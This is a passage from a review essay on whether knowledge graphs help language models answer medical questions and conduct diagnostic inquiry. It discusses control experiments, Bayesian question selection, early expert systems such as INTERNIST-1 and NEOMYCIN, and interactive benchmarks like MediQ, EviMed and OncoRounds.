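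Both systems are also far weaker than current models. They answer about 38% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best model reached 94.7% on the same examination questions, and a nine-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. The retraining therefore undermines researchers' claims for graph networks from around 2021, but it is weak evidence about how a graph affects a model that can reason through a case in text.

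### Why corrected answers are not a net gain

Zeng and colleagues also tested ten newer models from five families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, with the UMLS evidence in the prompt. They tried three forms of evidence: the relations around the linked concepts, only the paths from question to answer, and those paths with definitions and semantic types added. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly without evidence and counted how many it answered correctly with evidence.

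The models corrected some of their mistakes. Paths with definitions worked best for most models on MedQA and MedMCQA, while plain relations worked best for nine of the ten models on PubMedQA. Longer paths helped the Qwen models more than short ones, although most systems stop at two steps. In a small pilot where the models reasoned step by step, Gemma 4 31B corrected 17.6% of its errors with plain relations and 47.1% with the full paths. The three correction rates for gpt-oss-20b were 9.1%, 54.5% and 36.4%, which match 1, 6 and 4 questions out of 11, so the groups were probably very small.

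This recovery rate can't show whether the evidence helped overall, because it leaves out the questions that the model had already answered correctly. Some of those answers may change from right to wrong. If $A$ is the model's accuracy without evidence, $r$ the share of wrong answers that become right, and $h$ the share of right answers that become wrong, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-A)\,r-A\,h$$

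A model with 85% accuracy and a recovery rate of 30% gains 4.5 points if $h$ is zero. The gain disappears if the evidence turns 5.3% of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

Counts from another experiment show that the recovery rate reveals little. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model five retrieved documents per question, on three sets of 500 questions. The documents were ordinary text rather than graph facts, but the rates are calculated the same way. The table gives rates calculated from their counts and the model's accuracy without retrieval.

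| Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Recovery rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing examination) | 23 of 139 | 17 of 361 | 16.5% | +6 questions |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 11 of 96 | 13 of 404 | 11.5% | −2 questions |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 66 of 426 | 13 of 74 | 15.5% | +53 questions |

The recovery rates for MedQA and MedXpertQA are almost equal, but the net gain on MedXpertQA is nearly nine times as large because the model had so many more errors to correct. On MMLU-Pro, the model corrected more than a tenth of its errors and still ended up worse. (The accuracy changes that She and colleagues report, +2.4, −1.4 and +11.2 points, are somewhat different from what these counts imply, but they have the same signs.)

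Some recovery would happen even without evidence, because Zeng and colleagues ran the models with a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so asking again would correct some errors by luck. A program that picked one of four options at random would recover 25% of its errors, more than several of the models did in the pilot. Zeng and colleagues warn that the recovery rate doesn't show which form of evidence would raise overall accuracy most. They chose it because a question that a model gets wrong is less likely to be one it memorised in training.

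The problem is worse for the strongest models, which have few errors left to correct. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly. If a graph corrected half of the 40 wrong answers but made 2% of the correct ones wrong, the model would gain 20 correct answers and lose about 25.

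That benchmark compares models in pairs and counts how often both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, and both are wrong. Researchers could do the same for one model with and without a graph. *Return or Revise?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that revise a draft answer after reading retrieved passages. In one set-up, revision corrected 9.3% of all drafts and changed 3.1% from right to wrong.

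### Controls for a fair test

Comparing a system that uses a graph with the bare language model can't show how much of the gain comes from the graph, because the two differ in too many other ways. Researchers have used four other comparisons, each of which rules out one alternative explanation for the gain.

| Control | What the system receives | What an equal score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | The same layers and training, but no facts | The added machinery produced the gain |
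| Random graph | The same amount of material about unrelated concepts | The relevance of the facts did not matter |
| Shuffled graph | The right concepts with scrambled links | The system did not use the relations |
| Matched text | The same facts or training text without the graph | The graph form added nothing |

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the random control on several older systems, training each one five times. One test was marking medical terms. K-BERT, which inserts triples into sentences, scored 94.0 with the matching triples, 93.9 with random triples and 93.8 with random noise in place of triples. BERT alone scored 92.5, so K-BERT kept nearly all of its gain without the matching knowledge. Fu and colleagues suggest that the noise works like data augmentation, which varies training examples slightly so that a model learns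 more robustly.

Fu and colleagues also tested KeBioLM, which mixes UMLS concept vectors into a biomedical model. Across five tasks that involved marking terms in text, the model scored slightly higher with matching knowledge on two, slightly higher with random knowledge on two, and the same with both on the fifth. However, they changed the knowledge only during fine-tuning and testing. KeBioLM had already trained on the UMLS, so this experiment can't show whether that earlier training helped.

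Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of the shuffled control in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained systems on a graph of everyday knowledge, froze them, and then altered every link in the graph, for example by swapping relations or attaching a link to a different concept. Accuracy on commonsense questions hardly changed, even though the graph no longer made sense to a person.

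A random control used alone can overstate how much a system relies on the particular documents it retrieves. *RAG-GNN* (2026) adds retrieved documents to a network that groups proteins by function. Replacing the documents with random vectors made the groups worse, but giving each protein another protein's documents made almost no difference. The system had learned something from biological text in general, but very little from the text about each protein.

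*Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two of the controls on several question sets, and the results differ between sets. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Data | Intact graph | No graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

On DBLP, a database of computer science papers, the model needed the graph in its proper order. On PubMed, it needed the graph's contents but not their order. On the biomedical set, it did almost as well with no graph, and a shuffled graph made it worse. A study with only one of these comparisons would have missed some of these differences.

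Stronger models seem to make more use of a graph's structure. *HypoKG* (2026) has models propose hypotheses from paths in a biomedical graph. Scrambling the middle of each path but not its two ends lowered the score for keeping claims in proportion to the evidence from 2.81 to 2.01. The drop was large for Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but close to zero for BioMistral 7B in one version of the test. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in battery research. Given the real graph instead of a random one, Gemini 2.5 Flash included many more of the graph's concepts in its proposals, while Mistral 7B included hardly any more. Neither experiment measured accuracy on medical questions, but both are a reason not to assume that today's models would ignore a graph just because QA-GNN did.

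The control also has to resemble the real input. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests whether adding a document's headings to each passage helps a search program. Its placebo uses real headings from other documents, with the same depth and format and similar lengths. For a medical graph, the equivalent would be a real subgraph from another patient's question, with the same number of concepts and links.

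SCAI, the Buffalo system, would be a good candidate for a test that supplies the same number of triples from other questions. Elkin and colleagues compared it only with the model alone, and nobody has reported such a test.

### The same facts as a graph and as text

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, came closest to a matched-text test in medicine. They first tried PrimeKG on 150 to 200 MedQA questions with four OpenAI models of increasing strength. Either a program fetched triples near the question, or a language model wrote queries to the graph and corrected any that failed. No model gained or lost more than 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2 went from 92.7% to 92.0% with the better method. An earlier pilot with eight questions had shown a gain of 25 points for the weakest model and a loss of 12.5 for the strongest, but neither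 effect appeared in the larger run.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then invented drugs and diseases, put the facts about them in a graph, and asked questions that the graph could answer. All four models scored between 21% and 24% without the graph, about what guessing gives, and between 98.7% and 100% with it. The gain is partly a result of the test's design, since the graph contained the answer to every question. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph database. The PrimeKG result goes against their employer's interest, which makes it more persuasive.

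A further test used 40 invented facts and 80 questions. The model answered every question correctly when the source passage was put straight into the prompt as ordinary text, and also when a program first turned the passages into a graph. The graph version needed half as many calls to the language model, because the database could answer a repeated question by itself. The graph was also easier to audit, but it did not improve accuracy.

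Language models can sometimes answer questions about facts newer than their training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, because the ending of a drug's name often shows what kind of drug it is. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't indicate its use. The models answered correctly in one of 12 attempts, while a look-up in the graph gave the right answer.

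## What does diagnostic inquiry need beyond medical facts?

A graph look-up works well once somebody has asked a question, as with the new blood cancer drug. At the start of a consultation, though, the doctor has to choose which question to ask first. For that she needs to know not only facts about the diseases, but also how common they and their symptoms are and how serious a mistake would be.

### Three diseases and three questions

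Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases. Of the people who come in with this complaint, 60% have D1, 30% have D2 and 10% have D3. These are the prior probabilities, or priors. The doctor can ask about three findings. For each disease, the table gives the share of patients who have each finding, known as the likelihood.

| Finding | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5% |
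| B | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a disease once the doctor learns that the patient has a finding $F$:

$$P(D_i\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid D_i)\,P(D_i)}{\sum_j P(F\mid D_j)\,P(D_j)}$$

If the patient has B, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for D1, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for D2 and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for D3. These add up to 0.575, so the probability of D1 rises from 60% to 0.54/0.575, or about 94%.

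The doctor has to choose the question before she knows the answer, so she needs an average over the possible answers. Entropy measures how uncertain the differential is:

$$H=-\sum_i P(D_i)\log_2 P(D_i)$$

It is zero when one disease is certain, and in this example it starts at 1.30 bits. The information gain of a question is the starting entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$IG(F)=H-\big[P(F)\,H_{F}+P(\text{not }F)\,H_{\text{not }F}\big]$$

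A "yes" to B has a 57.5% chance and cuts the entropy to 0.37 bits, while a "no" leaves it at 1.30 bits. The probability-weighted average is 0.76 bits, so asking B reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits on average. The next table gives the same calculation for all three questions, with the probabilities of D1, D2 and D3 after each answer.

| Question | After "yes" (%) | After "no" (%) | Information gain |
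|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.5 / 31.9 / 0.6 | 30.0 / 22.5 / 47.5 | 0.23 bits |
| B | 93.9 / 5.2 / 0.9 | 14.1 / 63.5 / 22.4 | 0.53 bits |
| C | 22.2 / 11.1 / 66.7 | 65.9 / 32.9 / 1.2 | 0.27 bits |

Asking about symptom A is a poor choice, even though A is very common in D1, the most likely disease. A is almost as common in D2, so a "yes" leaves D1 about twice as likely as D2, as before. Asking about B is much better because it separates the two diseases the doctor most needs to tell apart.

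The best second question depends on the first answer. If the findings are independent of one another within each disease, then after a "no" to B, asking C gains 0.47 bits and asking A gains 0.39. After a "yes" to B, neither gains more than 0.03 bits. A good policy therefore chooses each question based on earlier answers, and a fixed questionnaire would waste questions on many patients. Always asking the question with the highest gain is a common rule of thumb, used by the recent graph-based system MedKGI, but it looks only one step ahead.

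### Costs, harms and when to stop

Questions and tests have different prices. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, describe a procedure called CuriosiTree that subtracts the price from the expected gain. At each step, a language model proposes possible actions and simulates their results, and the program picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$IG(a)-\lambda\,c(a)$$

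where $c(a)$ is the cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. They charged 2 for a question to the patient and 3 for a laboratory test, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, and they describe the prices as largely arbitrary. If B needed a laboratory test in the example above and A and C were questions, the three would score 0.23 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.03 for A, so B would still come first. CuriosiTree stops when its leading diagnosis reaches a set probability, and gives no diagnosis if the budget runs out before then.

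In fifty simulated consultations with a patient who had lupus, CuriosiTree reached the diagnosis more often and at lower cost than a program that chose actions at random. It also outperformed a version in which the model rated its own options and mostly chose to keep reasoning rather than gather information. Llama 3.1 70B played both doctor and patient, so the test is quite different from a real consultation.

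Stopping at a fixed level of confidence is risky because the rule ignores what happens if the diagnosis is wrong. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* identifies premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the others, as a common cause of error among clinicians. In the example, a program with a 90% confidence rule would make the same error by stopping as soon as the patient reported B, because the probability of D1 is then 94%. But one in 115 such patients has D3, and missing it would be serious if D3 is an emergency.

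Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, tied the decision to stop to the treatment that would follow. Suppose treatment brings a benefit $b$ to a patient who has the disease and does harm $h$ to one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is $p$, treating is worthwhile when $p\,b$ exceeds $(1-p)\,h$. The break-even point, in the form that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give in *The threshold model revisited*, is

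$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+b/h}$$

If treating D3 helps a patient who has it 19 times as much as it harms one who doesn't, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The threshold is low because missing D3 is much worse than treating it needlessly.

When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and she should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. She should test only between the two, where the result can change what she does. Assuming question C costs nothing and harms nobody, its thresholds are 0.3% and 33%. If D3's probability starts below 0.3%, a "yes" still leaves it under the 5% needed for treatment, and if it starts above 33%, a "no" still leaves it over 5%.

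The probability of D3 starts at 10%, so the doctor should ask about C. B has twice the information gain, but asking about it first would put D3 at either 0.9% or 22%. Both are between the two thresholds, so she would still have to ask about C. If delay is dangerous, she should ask about C first. The doctor with the chest-pain patient reasoned similarly when she checked early for a torn aorta that she did not expect to find.

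Djulbegovic and colleagues write that doctors rarely use the threshold model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those they act on. Among the possible reasons they give are that people don't maximise expected benefit in the way the theory assumes, and that the original formula does not explicitly include the patient's own values. In their revised formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. So the threshold model is better at describing what a good stopping rule must take into account than how clinicians think.

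### What a plain graph leaves out

Suppose a graph records a symptom for a disease whenever at least 10% of patients have it. Its five relevant triples link symptoms A and B to both D1 and D2, and symptom C to D3. Because A and B have the same links, no program could determine from the graph that B is more than twice as useful as A.

The problem extends beyond A and B. A program with only the triples might treat every link as certain and the three diseases as equally likely. Each of the three questions would then only separate D3 from the other two diseases, so each would gain 0.92 bits and the program could not rank them. It would also find no question that separates D1 from D2, although B does so very well.

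Diagnostic inquiry also requires knowing how often each finding occurs in each disease, how common the diseases are, how much harm a missed or mistaken diagnosis would do, and how much each test costs. The harms and costs are hard to store in a general knowledge graph because they vary with the patient and the hospital.

Some graphs do record how often findings occur. *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* lists the HPO's frequency categories: excluded (0%), very rare (1–4%), occasional (5–29%), frequent (30–79%), very frequent (80–99%) and obligate (100%). Curators can also enter exact counts. In an example from *Prenatal phenotyping*, 3 of 56 patients with hydrolethalus syndrome had short fingers or toes, a finding that affects nearly all patients with most of the 484 other diseases linked to it. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for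 correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* uses the HPO instead of SNOMED CT partly because the HPO includes frequency information.

Even the broad categories would solve part of the problem in the example. A would be "very frequent" in both D1 and D2, while B would be "very frequent" in D1 and only "occasional" in D2, so a program could use B to help tell them apart. But these annotations don't include how common or dangerous the disease itself is. Coverage is also incomplete. In 2013, 46,149 of the HPO's 110,301 links between diseases and findings had frequency information, according to *The Human Phenotype Ontology project*. Much of it came from Orphanet, which collects data on rare diseases. *The visualization of Orphadata neurology phenotypes* used a 2022 release of that data covering 4,254 diseases, each affecting fewer than one person in 2,000 in Europe. These data could help a program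 with a puzzling genetic syndrome, but much less with ordinary chest pain.

### INTERNIST-1: numbers on every link

Researchers saw the need for such numbers long before language models. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers began a program at the University of Pittsburgh meant to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the result. The program's knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work and held profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

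Each link between a disease and a finding carried two numbers. The frequency, from 1 to 5, estimated how often patients with the disease have the finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, estimated how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. For example, fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because so many other conditions cause it. Each finding also had an "import", which rated how important it was to explain. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives massive enlargement of the spleen an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1.

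The program turned these numbers into points. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice (evoking strength 1) adds 4 points and spider-like blood vessels on the skin (evoking strength 2) add 10. A history of alcoholism has a frequency of 4, so if the patient has no such history, the disease loses 15 points, for a total of −1. It also loses points for each finding it doesn't explain, and the size of the penalty depends on the finding's import.

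The gaps between scores then determined the next question:

- If the leading disease was 46 to 89 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program asked about findings specific to the leader.
- If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that are common in them, hoping that a few negative answers would eliminate some.
- If only two to four were that close, it asked whatever would spread their scores furthest.

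It asked about the patient's history before physical signs and left laboratory tests until last. It settled on a diagnosis when the leading candidate was 90 points ahead.

INTERNIST-1 had a policy for asking questions and a rule for stopping, as well as medical facts. But its numbers were the judgements of people who read the literature, which usually contained no real figures. The meaning of an evoking strength was also open to argument. Heckerman and Miller tested two probabilistic interpretations of it in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, one based on the official definition and the other on how the scoring used it. The program also counted overlapping findings, such as raised bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine, as separate evidence. It had no number for how dangerous it would be to miss a disease.

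Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses. It got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's doctors and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases in print. That is impressive for 1982, but the researchers had excluded cases with diseases missing from the knowledge base, and they judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. The test is also weak evidence of how well the program asked questions, because the researchers entered the published findings at the start.

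### MYCIN and NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on treating infections, had a different problem. It performed well, and its knowledge consisted of rules that a person could read, so William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains why that didn't work. One of the rules ran roughly like this:

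> If the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic, then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* or *E. coli*.

The rule stated a medical fact about alcoholism and two kinds of bacteria, but it also contained a plan, because MYCIN checked the conditions in order. The program had to establish meningitis, then establish that it was bacterial, and only then look for the organism. The condition about age kept the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule explained the order or the age condition. MYCIN had no separate record of the plan, and did not even have an entry stating that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

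MYCIN asked many of its questions in an order that had no medical basis. When several rules applied to the same goal, it tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student who copied its questions would have learned this arbitrary order. Clancey concluded that it was "not sufficient to show a student only MYCIN's solution", and that a teacher must also explain why the rules come in a particular order.

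Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, had already begun to rebuild the system with the strategy written separately, as general rules that mention no disease. Under one rule, if two diseases on the differential differ in some feature, such as how fast they develop, the program should ask a question that separates the two kinds. Under another, it should consider unusual causes. In a sample case, to find out whether the patient had leukaemia, the program first asked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences against infection. A "no" would have ruled out leukaemia and several other conditions at once.

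The general rules could not work with MYCIN's existing knowledge. To use "consider unusual causes", NEOMYCIN needed labels showing which organisms are unusual causes of each disease. Clancey and Letsinger also had to add other explanations for headache and fever, because MYCIN knew about only two kinds of infection and depended on its user to suspect one of them. Unravelling the old rules took many hours with the people who had written them. The sample case ran on a stripped-down version with one or two rules for most diseases, so it demonstrates the design but doesn't show that NEOMYCIN diagnosed patients better than MYCIN.

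A general diagnostic strategy can be applied to a knowledge graph only if the graph contains the information the strategy uses. A triple such as (meningitis, caused by, *E. coli*) lacks the information needed to apply the rule about unusual causes. A class hierarchy like SNOMED CT's is more useful, since a program could use it to ask about a broad class before a narrow one.

### Why finished cases teach little about asking

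A language model might still learn the missing probabilities and strategy from text, but the usual training material records the end of an inquiry. Suppose a written case of D1 describes a patient who had A and B but not C. Bayes' rule gives D1 a probability of 95% from these findings, whichever of the six possible orders the doctor obtained them in. Training a model to name the diagnosis penalises it according to the probability it gave D1. The penalty is the same whether the doctor asked the best question first or last, so the training doesn't favour either order.

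Examination questions have the same limit, because a model that only picks an answer never gets a penalty for a useless question.

Pretraining differs a little because the model also has to predict the findings themselves, word by word, so it learns something about which findings tend to go together. But it learns the conventional order of a medical write-up, with the history first and test results later, which may be quite unlike the order in which the doctor thought of things.

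Write-ups also leave out most of what the doctor did not find. If a case report doesn't mention a rash, the patient may have had no rash, or the doctor may not have looked. The HPO's curators record a count such as 9 out of 43 only if somebody ruled out the finding in the other 34 patients. Ordinary text isn't checked this way, so the frequencies a model learns from it probably reflect what doctors chose to look for and thought worth writing down.

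Cooper and colleagues designed CuriosiTree for a setting with no earlier records of actions and their results, where, as they point out, a policy can't be learned from data. The lack of records is an assumption of their set-up, not a finding about the text models are trained on. Some medical text does show inquiry in progress, such as decision trees in guidelines, textbook explanations of why one test comes before another, and published case conferences in which experts think aloud. A model that had learned accurate enough likelihoods could also, in principle, work out the information gain of a question it had never been taught to ask. So the argument shows only that the signal is weak. A possible remedy is to let the model choose questions and score the result.

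### The objection from content specificity

A serious counterargument from research on doctors is that skill in diagnosis is mostly knowledge of the particular disease area, with little general skill in investigating. If that is right, better-organised knowledge might lead to better questions.

In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched students and experienced doctors question people trained to act as patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews their findings. Both students and doctors formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathered information to test them. The experienced doctors formed better hypotheses, but not more of them or sooner. Performance on one case only weakly predicted performance on another, with a correlation typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Arthur Elstein, who led the Michigan State work with Lee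 Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, called this finding "content specificity" in their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*.

The later paper *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* also concludes that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content, since successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses. Norman describes an experiment in which teaching students to summarise cases in experts' abstract terms changed how they talked but not their diagnostic accuracy. In 1985, the evaluator Christine McGuire, quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, called general problem-solving skill a "chimera" that her colleagues kept pursuing despite the evidence.

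This is good evidence against teaching a model a questioning procedure with no medicine behind it, and NEOMYCIN's dependence on added knowledge fits it well. It is weaker support for adding more triples. The content that Norman has in mind includes a feel for probabilities and base rates, and memories of many individual patients, along with textbook facts. He describes an experiment in which people who learned how often each symptom occurs in a disease scored about 70%, against 58% for those who learned words like "usually". These are the numbers that a plain graph leaves out. (In a second experiment, people who learned the mechanisms of the diseases did about 10% better after a week than those who learned probabilities. That may be a fact about human memory, which a program wouldn't share.)

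A correlation between cases also can't detect an ability that everyone has. If all the students and doctors in these studies could already form and test hypotheses, that ability would produce no differences between them, and it would look unimportant even if nobody could make a diagnosis without it. A language model may lack this ability, and the studies can't show what happens without it. A single case is also a noisy measure of skill, which lowers the correlations somewhat.

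Norman thinks experts get their skill mainly from deliberate practice with many examples and feedback, not from knowledge handed to them. *Knowledge is not enough to solve the problems* (Kiesewetter, Ebersbach and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that medical students have difficulty applying what they know to actual cases. So the research on doctors seems to support both enriching a plain graph with frequencies and base rates and giving the model practice in using it.

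Language models make it easier than human doctors do to test whether medical knowledge is nearly sufficient for good diagnostic inquiry. A cardiologist who questions a patient badly about a skin complaint may not know enough dermatology. That explanation doesn't apply to a model that passes examinations across the whole of medicine, so if knowledge were nearly sufficient, the model should ask good questions in every specialty. Researchers have tested such models and found several kinds of failure.

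## Do models that know medicine ask the right questions?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model the same cases in a static evaluation, which presents the full case, and an interactive one, in which the model must ask for the findings. A model that diagnoses the full case but fails when it has to ask probably knows the facts about the disease. In the two largest comparisons, every model did worse when it had to ask, often by 20 to 40 percentage points. The reason for the drop is harder to establish, because a full case may contain findings that even a good questioner would not have obtained.

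### MediQ: models did worse when they could ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned written cases from MedQA and CRAFT-MD, a test with 140 skin cases, into consultations. The model under test saw the patient's age, sex and main complaint, together with a multiple-choice question. At each turn it could either ask the simulated patient something or answer the question.

GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of the MedQA questions correctly with the full case and 45.6% with only the opening information. When Li and colleagues told it that it could ask questions first, it scored 42.2%. Across all the models they tested, the option to ask lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% (not percentage points) compared with answering from the opening information alone. In most cases, the models asked nothing.

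The questions GPT-3.5 did ask were often repeats or had no answer in the record. When Li and colleagues deleted the repeats and rewrote each conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5's score rose by 5.7 points and passed the score for guessing. So the model had obtained some useful information but had trouble using it as a dialogue.

A separate confidence check helped more. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained the rating, and the program averaged three such ratings to decide whether to continue. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about a fifth and closed about half of the gap to its accuracy when given the full case.

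Those models are now old, and the multiple-choice format makes the scores hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 got 36.7% of the questions right with no information about the patient, when random guessing would give about 25%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a newer 30-billion-parameter model answers roughly 60–70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the opening information alone. A good final score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model asks good questions.

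### EviMed: counting what the model finds out

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) measured the questioning directly. Its benchmark, EviMed, has 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources: CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic, difficult journal cases, rare diseases and hospital records. AgentClinic is an earlier test in which a language model plays a patient who knows the symptoms but not the diagnosis.

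GPT-5-mini split every case into individual findings. The model being tested can question a simulated patient, who reveals at most two findings per answer, and order tests, whose results come from a simulated reporter. It has up to 16 turns before it must give a diagnosis. Because every finding is listed separately, Long and colleagues can calculate the model's information coverage, the share of the relevant findings it obtained.

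The average MedQA case in EviMed has about 28 findings, so a model with 31% coverage has found about nine. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses when the model is given the full case and when it has to ask questions, followed by the coverage.

| Model | MedQA: full case | Asking | Coverage | Rare diseases: full case | Asking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 78.0 | 31.3 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 42.7 |
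| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 92.5 | 70.5 | 44.3 | 61.5 | 24.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.5 | 54.0 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 19.5 | 5.0 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 68.0 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 23.2 |

GPT-5 lost almost 20 points on the MedQA cases and half of its score on the rare diseases when it had to ask for the findings. It obtained a smaller share of the findings than most weaker models but still made the most correct diagnoses, so it seems to infer more from fewer findings. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored almost the same on the full MedQA cases, but when they had to ask, DeepSeek obtained more of the findings and scored 9.5 points higher.

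Making a model larger improved its diagnoses but not its questions. When Qwen2.5 read the full case, its diagnostic accuracy, averaged over the five sources, rose from 36.5% with 7 billion parameters to 51.1% with 72 billion. Its coverage was 50.1% at the smaller size and 49.4% at the larger.

Coverage is a crude measure because it gives every finding the same weight, so a doctor who asks one decisive question and stops would score badly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about which findings are necessary. Even so, on the two hardest sets, the models had higher coverage in the cases they got right than in those they got wrong. Asking more questions when prompted by REFINE, Long and colleagues' feedback method, generally improved coverage and diagnosis.

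### A medical model that asked worse

Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on clinical data. The two models were almost equally accurate on the full MedQA cases (68.0% and 67.0%), but when they had to ask for the findings, Meditron was right in 20.5% of cases and Llama in 57.5%. The pattern was the same on the other sources. On average, Meditron was 2 points more accurate than Llama with the full case but about half as accurate when asking, and it obtained 30% of the findings, compared with 53% for Llama.

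This comparison is unusually direct, because one model is the other plus medical training. But the training may have damaged Meditron's ability to hold any kind of conversation. A model that has seen a lot of text with complete information might answer too early, ignore instructions about how to request a test, or lose track after several turns. Long and colleagues did not test the two models on conversations outside medicine, so their results can't show whether any damage was general. If it was, the result shows a risk of fine-tuning but is weak evidence about how medical knowledge affects inquiry.

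Meditron also wasn't trained on a knowledge graph, so its result isn't evidence that adding triples to a model would make its questions worse. It does show that a developer who tests a medical model only on full cases could miss a very large loss.

### OncoRounds and the named reasoning errors

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) evaluated 32 models on OncoRounds, a test of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round in which genetic and other detailed results become available. The model can request one item per turn. At the end of each round it gives a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

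The 32 models averaged 56.3% overall accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 68.1%. All of them did worst on the differential diagnosis, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% on the main diagnosis. Models that requested more of the available data were more accurate overall (R = 0.69). On average, the models requested about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, which held the genetic results that often decide the treatment. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last.

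The correlation doesn't prove that more requests would have made a given model more accurate. A generally stronger model may both request more and reason better, and newer models did tend to score higher (R = 0.51).

Braitsch and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for errors known from research on doctors. The man with chest pain can illustrate the three most common:

- Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, would have been deciding on acid reflux after the normal electrocardiogram.
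- Anchoring means holding on to a first impression in spite of contrary evidence. His doctor would have done this if she had still believed in reflux after the second troponin result.
- Search satisficing means ending the search at the first plausible explanation. She would have done this if she had thought of a heart attack and never asked about a torn aorta.

The abstract calls these the dominant failure modes and compares the models to novice clinicians. The evidence for both claims is thin. The search for errors relied on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and found errors in only 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning (8.8%). The list of errors also left out incomplete work-ups and missed findings, because the scoring already covered them. No doctors took the test, so the study did not directly compare the models with novices.

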